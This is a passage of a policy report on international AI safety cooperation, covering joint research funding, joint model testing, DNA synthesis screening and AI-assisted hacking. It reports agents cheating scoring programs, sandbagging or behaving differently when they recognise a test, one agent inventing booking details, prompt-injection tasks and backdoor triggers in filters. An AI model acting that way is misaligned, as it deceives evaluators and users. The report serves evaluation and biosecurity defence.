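Suppose research institutes in two rival countries, A and B, want to build a filter that recognises text about making dangerous pathogens, so that developers can remove such text from their training data. The institutes plan to pool their examples, train one filter on them and give it to developers in both countries.

The institutes first ask whether the project would advance capabilities everywhere. Removing text mostly takes knowledge away from a model, but software that sorts billions of web pages can also pick out the best-written ones, and better data makes better models. They therefore agree to work only on recognising hazardous text, not on general tools for improving data.

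The institutes then consider which country would gain more. If A's developers are better at preparing data, B's engineers could learn a lot by watching them. The institutes decide to use published methods and small open-weight models, and to keep both countries' companies out of the experiments.

Sensitive information is a more serious problem. A filter learns to detect dangerous passages from labelled examples, and a collection of the most dangerous ones would be useful to anyone trying to build a weapon. Each institute therefore keeps its own collection. The institutes agree on written categories, train their own filters and exchange the filters only for testing. If institute A's filter catches 94 of the 100 passages in institute B's secret test set, B can report the score without revealing any of the passages.

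Under this arrangement, B learns of six passages that A's filter misses, and it could keep quiet about the pattern and exploit it later. The institutes can reduce this danger by agreeing to report the category of every miss. This helps A improve its filter without seeing the text, though A would still depend on B's honesty. Someone in B could also sabotage a filter trained there by adding a hidden trigger phrase that lets any text through, so A's developers should use only filters trained in A, with code that independent experts can inspect.

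The institutes share categories, code and error rates. Each institute's filter will probably be worse than one trained on both collections, but neither country has to trust the other with its most dangerous material. If the project had been worthless without pooling the passages, the institutes should have dropped it or offered it to closer allies.

### Organising and paying for the work

Much joint research needs no new organisation. American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to data that Bucknall and colleagues cite. In AI safety, American researchers' papers had co-authors from China more often than from the United Kingdom until at least 2022, the last complete year in the data, but most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. A paper with authors in several foreign countries counts once for each country,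 so the countries' shares can't be added together. The data also don't show what each author contributed or whether the collaborations have continued since.

Governments can build on these ties by running parallel national programmes. They agree on a list of questions, each pays its own researchers, and the researchers compare results. Because no money crosses a border and each government decides what to publish, this arrangement suits rivals best. It also lets one country check another's findings independently. But nobody is responsible for the whole list, so five countries may all fund the same fashionable topic and neglect a dull but important one. The partners can avoid this by assigning each question to a named country and meeting once a year to check what each has funded.

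In a pooled fund, several funders contribute to one budget and choose projects together. The UK-led Alignment Project works this way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million, and by February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists the other backers, which include AISI's Canadian and Australian counterparts, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropic funders, but no Chinese organisation.

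The fund supports research on how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and on how to design systems that don't try. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out both problems.

Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications for the first round. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects received funding. Fewer than one application in 13 succeeded, which suggests that researchers had many more ideas worth funding than the programme had money for, although people outside the process cannot judge the rejected proposals. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. Researchers could also receive computing time and advice from AISI's own alignment team.

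The projects vary widely. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. A Stanford group is trying to make the results of AI training more predictable, and will also test whether a technical change can speed up training and improve performance. Even a fund devoted to alignment therefore has to watch for research that also makes AI more capable.

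Money from AI companies makes a pooled fund larger but raises doubts about its independence. OpenAI says its contribution does not influence how the fund selects projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Advisers are also likely to have ties to grant holders in such a small field. Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports, and LawZero is one of the grant holders. Neither the donation nor the overlap is evidence of impropriety, but anyone setting up a similar fund should publish rules on when advisers must withdraw from a decision and give donors no vote on individual grants.

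The fund's future is uncertain. AISI had planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026, but by August it said it would probably not run a similar programme that year, although it still expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers can't easily hire staff or train students if they don't know when the next round will open. A government joining a pooled fund should ask for commitments covering at least two rounds.

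Private funders can move faster and spend more than governments. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy, has awarded $160 million to the alignment research organisation Resolution, more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding. Resolution receives $108 million up front, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and its computing needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Governments could copy this structure to avoid giving a new body more money than it can use. They may also have to compete with privately funded organisations for staff. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, was AISI's chief scientist when the UK government announced the Alignment Project.

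### A shared laboratory

A more ambitious option is a laboratory that several countries own and run together. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics organisation near Geneva. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five distinct concepts behind the phrase, so a government that receives a proposal for a CERN for AI should first ask what the laboratory would do. The paper proposes assessing the value of each concept with Porter's five forces, a method that companies use to judge whether a market is worth entering.

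Porter's method covers the power of suppliers, the power of customers, substitutes, the threat of new entrants, and rivalry among existing organisations. Several of these are discouraging for a safety research laboratory. It would mainly need advanced chips, which few companies make, and expert researchers, whom AI companies can pay more. Its customers would be developers, who could ignore its results. Companies' own safety teams and national institutes already offer substitutes, and a well-funded newcomer such as Resolution can enter the field at any time and compete for the same researchers.

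The case is better for work that existing organisations can't do. Some safety experiments need more computing power than a university can afford, and several states could buy it together. Bucknall and colleagues add that a shared computing cluster could be used to test verification. The partners could try out methods of proving what a computer is running before asking anyone to install them in a national data centre. But the cluster would also carry the higher risks that Bucknall and colleagues assign to infrastructure. The partners would need to agree on who may use it, for what purpose, and who can read the logs.

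ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, shows what to expect from a large shared facility. The United States, China and Russia are all members, so rivals can evidently share the cost of such a project for many years. But it is nine years behind schedule. Operations are now due to begin in 2034 and energy-producing reactions five years later, and private fusion companies may achieve those reactions first.

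An AI laboratory might avoid some of those delays because it could rent computers and start within months, while ITER has to build a unique machine. Delay would do more damage, though, because an AI laboratory that opened nine years late would have been designed to study models nobody used any more, whereas a late fusion reactor can still run its planned experiments. Competition is also much fiercer in AI, where companies already earn billions from the technology. A small group of allies could therefore sensibly begin with a pooled fund and add shared computers when a specific experiment requires them, while rivals would do better to keep their laboratories separate.

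### Signs of failure

Joint research can fail even while the partners keep meeting and publishing papers. The easiest failure to spot is an agenda without money. The Singapore Consensus identifies many urgent problems but has no budget of its own. A government can ask each partner how much it has set aside for a given topic, who will receive the money and when. If the partners have only planned another conference, the agenda hasn't yet led to joint research.

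Partners may also pick a topic because it is harmless. A project that carries almost no risk of helping a rival may be well designed, or it may concern something that neither side cares about. Officials can tell the difference by asking what a developer or a government would do differently if the research succeeded. If research on the pathogen filter succeeded, for example, developers would remove certain text before training their models. If nobody can say what would change, the partners have probably avoided the hard subject.

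Even good results may go unused. The Singapore Consensus says that established methods, such as monitoring and adversarial testing, could probably have prevented some recent incidents. It also says that the largest barrier to labelling AI-generated content is getting companies to build the tools into their products. More research will not fix this, so the partners should find a developer willing to try the result before they fund the work. A year after the work ends, they should check how many developers are using the result. If none are, the next grant should go towards finding out why.

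## Testing models together

In joint testing, institutes from several countries apply the methods developed through joint research to a particular model. They agree on a question, get access to the model, settle on a method, run the test, compare their results and decide what to publish. The early steps matter most, because institutes that have tested different versions of a model, or scored it by different rules, can't make their results comparable afterwards.

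### Agreeing on the question

The question "Is this model safe?" is too vague to test. France's institute, in advice that AISI summarises, recommends that evaluators first establish what decision their work will inform, who will make it and which results would change it. For example, a health ministry deciding whether hospitals may let an AI agent handle patient records needs to know how often the agent sends a record to the wrong person, and it should test the version that hospitals would buy. A cybersecurity agency deciding whether to warn those hospitals about the same model would need a different test. It needs to know what attackers could do with the model, so it should test a version without safeguards.

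The French institute also suggests starting with a light test and going deeper only if that test finds something, which suits institutes with few staff. Partners should also decide whether they want to judge a model or improve the test. The network's joint exercises have mostly aimed to improve tests, so participants chose a variety of models and did not name the models.

### Getting access to the model

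An institute can download an open-weight model or pay to use other released models. To learn about a model's dangers before its release, the institute needs the developer to provide early access, often to a version with weaker safeguards. The American centre has such agreements with five developers and had run more than 40 evaluations by the time it signed the latest three, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

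The British institute has similar agreements, but it has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Most of the companies it depends on are American, so the US government can also interrupt its access.

The two countries once tested models together. In November 2024, UK AISI reported that their institutes had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a British minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to get Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release.

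On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models on 22 September. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to its report in Business Standard.

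A senior American official said the companies were American and the government had followed this policy "with every new frontier model". The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The concern is reasonable, since a model that is good at finding software flaws may find them in American networks. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release early that month, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or it left room for British tests.

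The British government avoided a public quarrel, saying it was still working closely with the United States and that no country could tackle these risks alone. President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed course on the request. Trump's spokespeople did not immediately comment, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access.

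Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for the breakthrough, according to NDTV Profit. Asked whether it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI got access again that autumn. OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

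### If a country hosts no leading developer

The dispute lasted weeks, but several new models reached customers in that time. It was also the second interruption of the year. American export controls had already forced Anthropic to temporarily suspend access to its newest models, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. If Britain, a close ally with the best-funded institute, can lose access this way, other countries should expect the same risk.

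An agreement with a developer should therefore specify which version of the model the institute will get, how many days it will have to test it, and how much notice the developer must give before withdrawing access. The institute should seek a similar written understanding with the developer's home government. A determined government could still interrupt access, but the two documents would make it harder to do so quietly.

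An institute is better protected by being useful. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its tests of unreleased models. A developer that learns of such flaws in time to fix them has a reason to argue for the institute's access. Britain announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Few countries can match that, but a smaller institute can specialise in something the large ones lack. Kenya, for example, wrote its own set of fraud tasks for one of the network's exercises.

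A country can also rely on a partner with better access. UK AISI reported that it agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. In November, Britain and Norway said in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* that they would explore exchanging knowledge of what advanced systems can do and what risks they pose. But Norway would then depend on two other governments, because Britain can't pass on findings about a model it never received.

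Every institute should keep the staff and computers it needs to test models after release. These tests give later warning than pre-release tests, but institutes can run them on open-weight models without a foreign government's consent.

### Fixing the method first

Two tests from 2026 show how much a result can depend on the method. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can solve completely. In September it tested GPT-6 Astra on them with two harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model the task and its tools, and manages how much of its earlier work the model can still access. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

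The first figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and the second for estimating what Astra can do with its maker's tools. If one government reported the first and another the second, they would seem to disagree about the model, though they had only tested it with different software.

The other example concerns scoring. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR put the time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

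If two governments had agreed to consult each other whenever a model's time horizon passed 40 hours, roughly a working week, either of METR's two higher figures would have required them to meet, but its lowest would not. If they had not agreed on a scoring rule beforehand, each government could have picked the one that suited it after seeing the results.

The network's guidance for evaluators covers both the settings under which a model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them. Before a joint test, the partners should write down at least the model version, the harness and tools, the number of attempts, the limits on time and computation, and how they will treat cheating and unfinished attempts.

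### The exercises of 2024 and 2025

The network ran its first joint exercise in November 2024 and its second in February 2025, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

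The same nine participants ran the third exercise in July 2025, this time on AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on cybersecurity. The United States did not take part, although the cybersecurity strand used code that the US centre had written.

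In Singapore's strand, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that required the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. The rest were harmless but easy to handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. Singapore ran the tests with simulated tools, and people fluent in each language judged the results.

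The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These figures don't measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in such technical failures. Translation also introduced errors. An agent could fail because the institutes had translated a name in the task but not in the simulated tool.

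The larger model did slightly better overall in English, but the smaller one did not, and no language was consistently the least safe. The sample was too small for fine comparisons. The institutes ran each task only once per model and language, and with 156 tasks, chance alone could easily move a result by up to 8 percentage points either way if the true pass rate were 40%.

The institutes also tried using two AI models as judges. One disagreed with the human judges in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For example, they classed a request to transfer money out of stolen accounts as harmless. An AI judge can save weeks of work, but partners who rely on one need people to check a sample of its judgments in every language.

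In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two open models hacking exercises from two public benchmarks and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Rewording the instructions, removing a tool or doubling the limit on how much text the model could process made no significant difference.

The number of attempts mattered more. On the easier benchmark, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some of its ten attempts but not in others, so an institute that allowed a single attempt could have missed abilities that another institute found. Results became steadier over the first five attempts but barely any steadier after that, so five would be a sensible minimum for similar tests.

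### Two institutes, one test, different scores

In 2026 Singapore and Korea examined how much results vary when two institutes build the same test separately. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 office and personal tasks, six designed by each institute. In one, an agent had to schedule a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting, without revealing that its own side was considering a lawsuit.

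Both institutes used the same three models, the same scoring criteria and the same AI judge, and each ran every task ten times per model. But each institute built its own software. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent did everything correctly and safely.

| Model | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
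| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

The institutes would rank the models in the same order on either set of tasks, and most of their scores are close. The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks, where Singapore would report success in well over half of its runs and Korea in about a third. The gap came almost entirely from competence. Model B met every safety criterion in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98.3% of Korea's, but it did the whole job correctly in only 58.3% of Singapore's and 35.0% of Korea's.

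Baek and colleagues can't tell which difference in the software caused this, because they deliberately left several in place. For instance, Korea's agents had to call a tool to ask the simulated user a question, while Singapore's could ask directly. To find the cause, partners would have to change one feature at a time, as in the cybersecurity strand.

Unfinished tasks can also distort the results. Singapore left out 17 runs of Korea's tasks that reached Singapore's step limit. Counting them as failures would lower Model B's score on those tasks from 36.4% to 33.3%. An agent that gives up early may also look safe, since it can't leak a secret in an email it never sends. In Korea's runs of its own tasks, 19.1% of the safety criteria never applied because Model C didn't get far enough, compared with 2.5% in Singapore's runs of the same tasks. A joint report should therefore show how often the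 agents faced a risk, as well as how often they handled it safely.

### When a model recognises the test

A test predicts a model's behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. In at least seven of the 312 English runs in the third joint exercise, agents appeared to recognise that they were in a simulation. One agent complied with a request to create a fake identity and use it to apply for an American social security number. It described this as an exercise and advised using such simulations responsibly.

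Agents also rarely recognized that they were being tested in the exercise by Singapore and Korea, and did so only in a flight-booking task. When the booking site didn't open, one agent reasoned that it was in a test environment, invented the reservation details and started adding the flights to the user's calendar.

A model that recognizes a test can distort the result in either direction. If it thinks nothing is real, it may do something harmful that it would refuse to do for an actual customer, so the test exaggerates the danger. The test can also understate the danger, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. A high score on such a test is therefore more informative than a low one. A model that breaks into a simulated network without cheating has shown it can do so under those conditions, whereas one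 that fails may have lacked the ability or held back. The counts above are minimums, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

More realistic tests help. Singapore and Korea disguised local addresses and file paths and changed file dates to fit the test scenario. Korea also connected its agents to some live services. But an agent connected to live services can do real damage, so tests of dangerous skills usually have to be simulated.

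The partners can at least measure the problem. They can search the agents' written reasoning for signs that they recognised the test, and report those runs separately. They can also give the model the same task in a realistic setting and an obviously artificial one. If it behaves differently, they shouldn't treat either result as a forecast of how it will behave in use.

### Deciding what to publish

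Partners can share some parts of a dangerous-capability test much more widely than others:

| Material | Who might see it | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aims, methods and settings | Everyone | Small, if they leave out ways around safeguards |
| Scores | The developer, then partner governments, then the public | A high score tells criminals which model to use |
| Full prompts and answers | Named staff who need them | They may help an attacker, or end up in training data |

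Even harmless test prompts can end up in training data, and a model that has seen the questions can score well from memory, which makes the test worthless. Baek and colleagues nevertheless published the complete scoring criteria for two of their office tasks. That seems right for material that would not help an attacker, since it lets other institutes check the work.

Institutes also have to decide whether to name the models. Both joint reports leave the names out, which probably makes it easier for institutes to work with each other and with developers, but another government can't act on a warning about "Model B". The British government refused in January 2026 to give a "running commentary" on which models AISI was testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An institute that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason to keep quiet about bad results.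 Institutes should therefore agree before the test who will see the results and when, and how long the developer will have to fix a flaw before the institutes publish.

Good tests take a lot of work to build, so sharing them is attractive. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building a simulated company network, which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in little more than five hours. But every partner with a copy of a test could leak it.

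As with the pathogen filter, institutes that don't trust each other can each keep a secret set of prompts and exchange only the scores. They should also run a common set of harmless tasks. If their scores on the harmless set differ widely, their scores on the secret sets probably aren't comparable.

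## Preventing misuse across borders

A joint test may show that a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a hospital's network. That person still has to get access to the model, turn its advice into an attack and escape the police. Governments can intervene at each stage, and a failure at one does less damage if the intervention at the next succeeds.

| Stage | What governments can do together | How an attacker may respond |
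| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the model | Require developers to check customers and block known offenders | Switch to an open-weight model |
| Access to materials | Require suppliers to screen orders | Buy from a country without the rule |
| Detection | Pass on reports of refused orders and network intrusions | Spread the activity over several companies or countries |
| Pursuit | Preserve evidence and extradite suspects | Operate from a country that won't cooperate |

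A biological attack requires physical material, which usually has to come from a supplier. A hacker needs little more than a computer and a model, so defence against cyberattacks depends more on fixing vulnerable systems before they are attacked.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Researchers can order a piece of DNA online by sending a supplier its sequence, a string of letters that stand for chemical units called nucleotides. The supplier then makes the molecule and ships it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes this step as the natural place for a safeguard, because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule.

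Suppliers that screen their orders use software to compare each sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins. Drawing on his experience running such a company, Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that after a match, the supplier looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many matches are innocent, since vaccine developers need parts of dangerous viruses. Suppliers can't tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker by the sequence alone, so the customer check matters as much as the sequence check.

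Some laboratories make their own DNA on benchtop machines. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), recommends that manufacturers check who is buying these machines and make sure the machines identify dangerous sequences before producing them.

### Which governments require screening

Several governments are moving towards compulsory screening, but none of those in the table yet requires it of every supplier.

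| Jurisdiction | Position in 2026 | Who has to comply, or would have to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Policy issued in November, in full force from October 2027 | Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research |
| European Union | Law proposed in December 2025, not yet adopted | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled in a dispute over genetic modification | Suppliers, including private ones |
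| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Nobody |
| China and India | No national policy | Nobody |

Most of these entries come from Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. They expect the EU to adopt its law in 2027, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. That may be optimistic, because in mid-2026 the main regulation was still awaiting translation into all the EU's languages, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that British ministers were also considering a screening law. Britain could achieve little, however, without the other main centres of DNA production.

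The American policy works through buyers by requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* To qualify, a supplier must check its customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST has verified. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that verified software has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

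This improves on asking companies to vouch for themselves, because NIST will test both the software and the suppliers. But an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. NIST's duties also depend on available money, and a later president can revise the policy. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many benchtop machines already in use, which manufacturers are encouraged but not obliged to replace.

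Two bills in Congress would extend screening to private buyers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI supported compulsory screening in an open letter, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leading American DNA manufacturers also signed the letter, so the support does not come only from AI companies, which have an obvious interest in a safeguard that another industry has to operate.

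### Why orders go to the least careful supplier

Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally forces a supplier to turn a customer away, so a supplier that skips it can offer lower prices and faster delivery. This resembles the earlier example of two countries whose companies sell access to a model without checking customers.

Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, cite a map of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, only 69 of which have publicly identifiable screening. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used, largely because few of those countries have clear rules. The figure of 69 probably understates how much screening takes place, since a supplier may screen without advertising it and the biggest suppliers handle far more orders than the smallest.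 Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to an industry consortium whose members promise to screen.

A supplier's promise to screen orders is also weak evidence of protection. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Of these, 36 shipped fragments sufficient to reconstruct the virus, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the consortium. The test predates the new American policy, but any government that relies on suppliers' own statements should take it seriously.

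Suppliers also use different lists of dangerous sequences. As *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* points out, a customer refused by one company may therefore succeed with another. If four out of five suppliers would refuse a particular order, an attacker who approaches suppliers at random has a 20% chance of success with the first. That chance rises to 67% within five attempts and 89% within ten if nobody follows up the refusals, but stays at 20% if the first refusal leads to an arrest.

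Countries that screen orders should therefore share reports of those refused. Under the American policy, these reports go to federal authorities such as the FBI, so other countries will learn of them only if those authorities pass them on. Mehta and Hopkins warn that mistrust between the United States and China can prevent such sharing. A practical agreement would name one office in each country to receive reports, specify what each report must contain and protect suppliers from lawsuits when they report a customer in good faith.

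### Raising the minimum

A country with a large market can spread its rules abroad without a treaty. Buyers in the United States account for 30–40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide, and foreign suppliers that want their business would have to follow American rules. Mehta and Hopkins think a rule for the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, but the November policy covers only federally funded buyers. Other governments could add to the pressure by attaching the same condition to their own research grants, which is usually faster than passing a law.

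Market pressure won't affect a small supplier that sells only to local customers. Zakaria and colleagues warn against demanding the most advanced screening from such companies at once, because they may give up on screening altogether. They propose starting with basic software, simple identity checks, record-keeping and a named person to handle suspicious orders, and adding more demanding checks later. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Switzerland, already offers free screening software, the Common Mechanism, developed with experts from four continents. It chose Switzerland so that the software would not appear to belong to any one power.

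Gradual improvement has a drawback that Zakaria and colleagues treat too lightly. A basic certificate may give false reassurance if buyers can't tell a beginner from a supplier with strong controls. To prevent this, governments could limit what each kind of supplier may sell. A supplier with basic checks could fill ordinary orders but would have to pass any order the software flags to a better-equipped company.

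In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) set a 2030 target for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to prevent attackers from learning which suppliers would let an order through. Regulators should therefore publish only combined test results and send each supplier its own score privately, although this makes it harder for honest buyers to avoid careless suppliers.

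### AI-designed proteins

Most screening software looks for sequences similar to those of known pathogens and toxins. But a protein's function depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can produce similar shapes. AI design tools may therefore be able to change a harmful protein's sequence so that the protein still works but the software no longer detects it.

In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in the journal *Science* that they had tested this possibility on computers. They used AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern and ran more than 70,000 variants through screening software. Many got past it. Before publishing, the researchers worked with software makers, DNA suppliers and IBBIS to fix the software. The updated versions caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

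The researchers didn't make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. The remaining 3% also matter, because someone with a design tool can generate as many variants as they like. But the repair is a good model for cooperation, because the researchers first told the people who could fix the problem and left the most sensitive data with IBBIS, which decides who may see it.

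A single fix to screening software won't last. Zakaria and colleagues cite a later test in which updated programs differed in how well they recognised fragments of AI-redesigned sequences. Monrad and colleagues say AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate without further updates, and admit that screening could become less robust than they had hoped. Governments that require screening therefore also need to pay for regular testing and set a deadline for installing updates. Otherwise, a small supplier running last year's software could comply with the law and still miss sequences that its competitors would catch.

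### Can AI help a novice in the laboratory?

Controls on DNA matter more if AI enables untrained people to use it. The research organisation Active Site tested whether it does in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, and published the results in February 2026. The trial assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks similar to those involved in making a virus, either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone.

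The main outcome was whether participants completed the central sequence of tasks. In the group with AI, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the other group. That is about four people versus five, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The researchers also estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical single task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with AI making success about a quarter less likely, having no effect, or making success more than two and a half times as likely. Participants with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

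The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists in a few weeks. It can't show what later models would do, and it provides little evidence about trained biologists or organised groups, who may fail for different reasons. Citing the trial as proof that AI is harmless in biology overstates the findings, as does citing the 1.4 estimate without its interval.

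A larger trial with current models would be a sensible project for several governments to fund jointly. Researchers would need roughly 870 participants, nearly six times as many as Active Site had, to distinguish reliably between success rates of 5% and 10% (at the usual 80% power and 5% significance). Partners could each run part of the trial in their own laboratories, using the same harmless materials and scoring rules. They should agree beforehand on which details to withhold, since a precise account of where participants got stuck would show others what help novices need.

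### Cyberattacks

UK AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into, to measure the threat from AI-assisted hacking. One range imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps to take over. Early in 2026 AISI compared seven models released over 18 months, giving each the same amount of computation. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra later broke into the harder simulated AISI network mentioned earlier.

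These results show that models have become much better at linking many small steps into a complete attack. They do not show how likely an attack on an actual company would be to succeed, because the 32-step range had no security staff trying to stop the intruder and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Governments could make such tests more useful by adding defenders and ordinary security software, then measuring how long an intruder goes unnoticed.

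Developers can reduce the danger by giving defenders early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to large technology firms and organisations that maintain widely used software, without releasing it to the public. This gave them a chance to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Because the same software runs all over the world, a repair made in one country can protect users in others.

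Such a programme does less for systems that only one country uses. A national payment network or tax system may run on software that no large technology firm maintains, and its operators can't search it without access to the model. Governments could ask developers to include a few such operators from each partner country, or to let a trusted institute search the systems for them. The developer's home government may object, as the dispute over AISI's access showed, and may also worry that a foreign agency would use the model for espionage. An agreement should therefore name the systems to be searched and require the operator to record every use.

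### Sharing vulnerabilities

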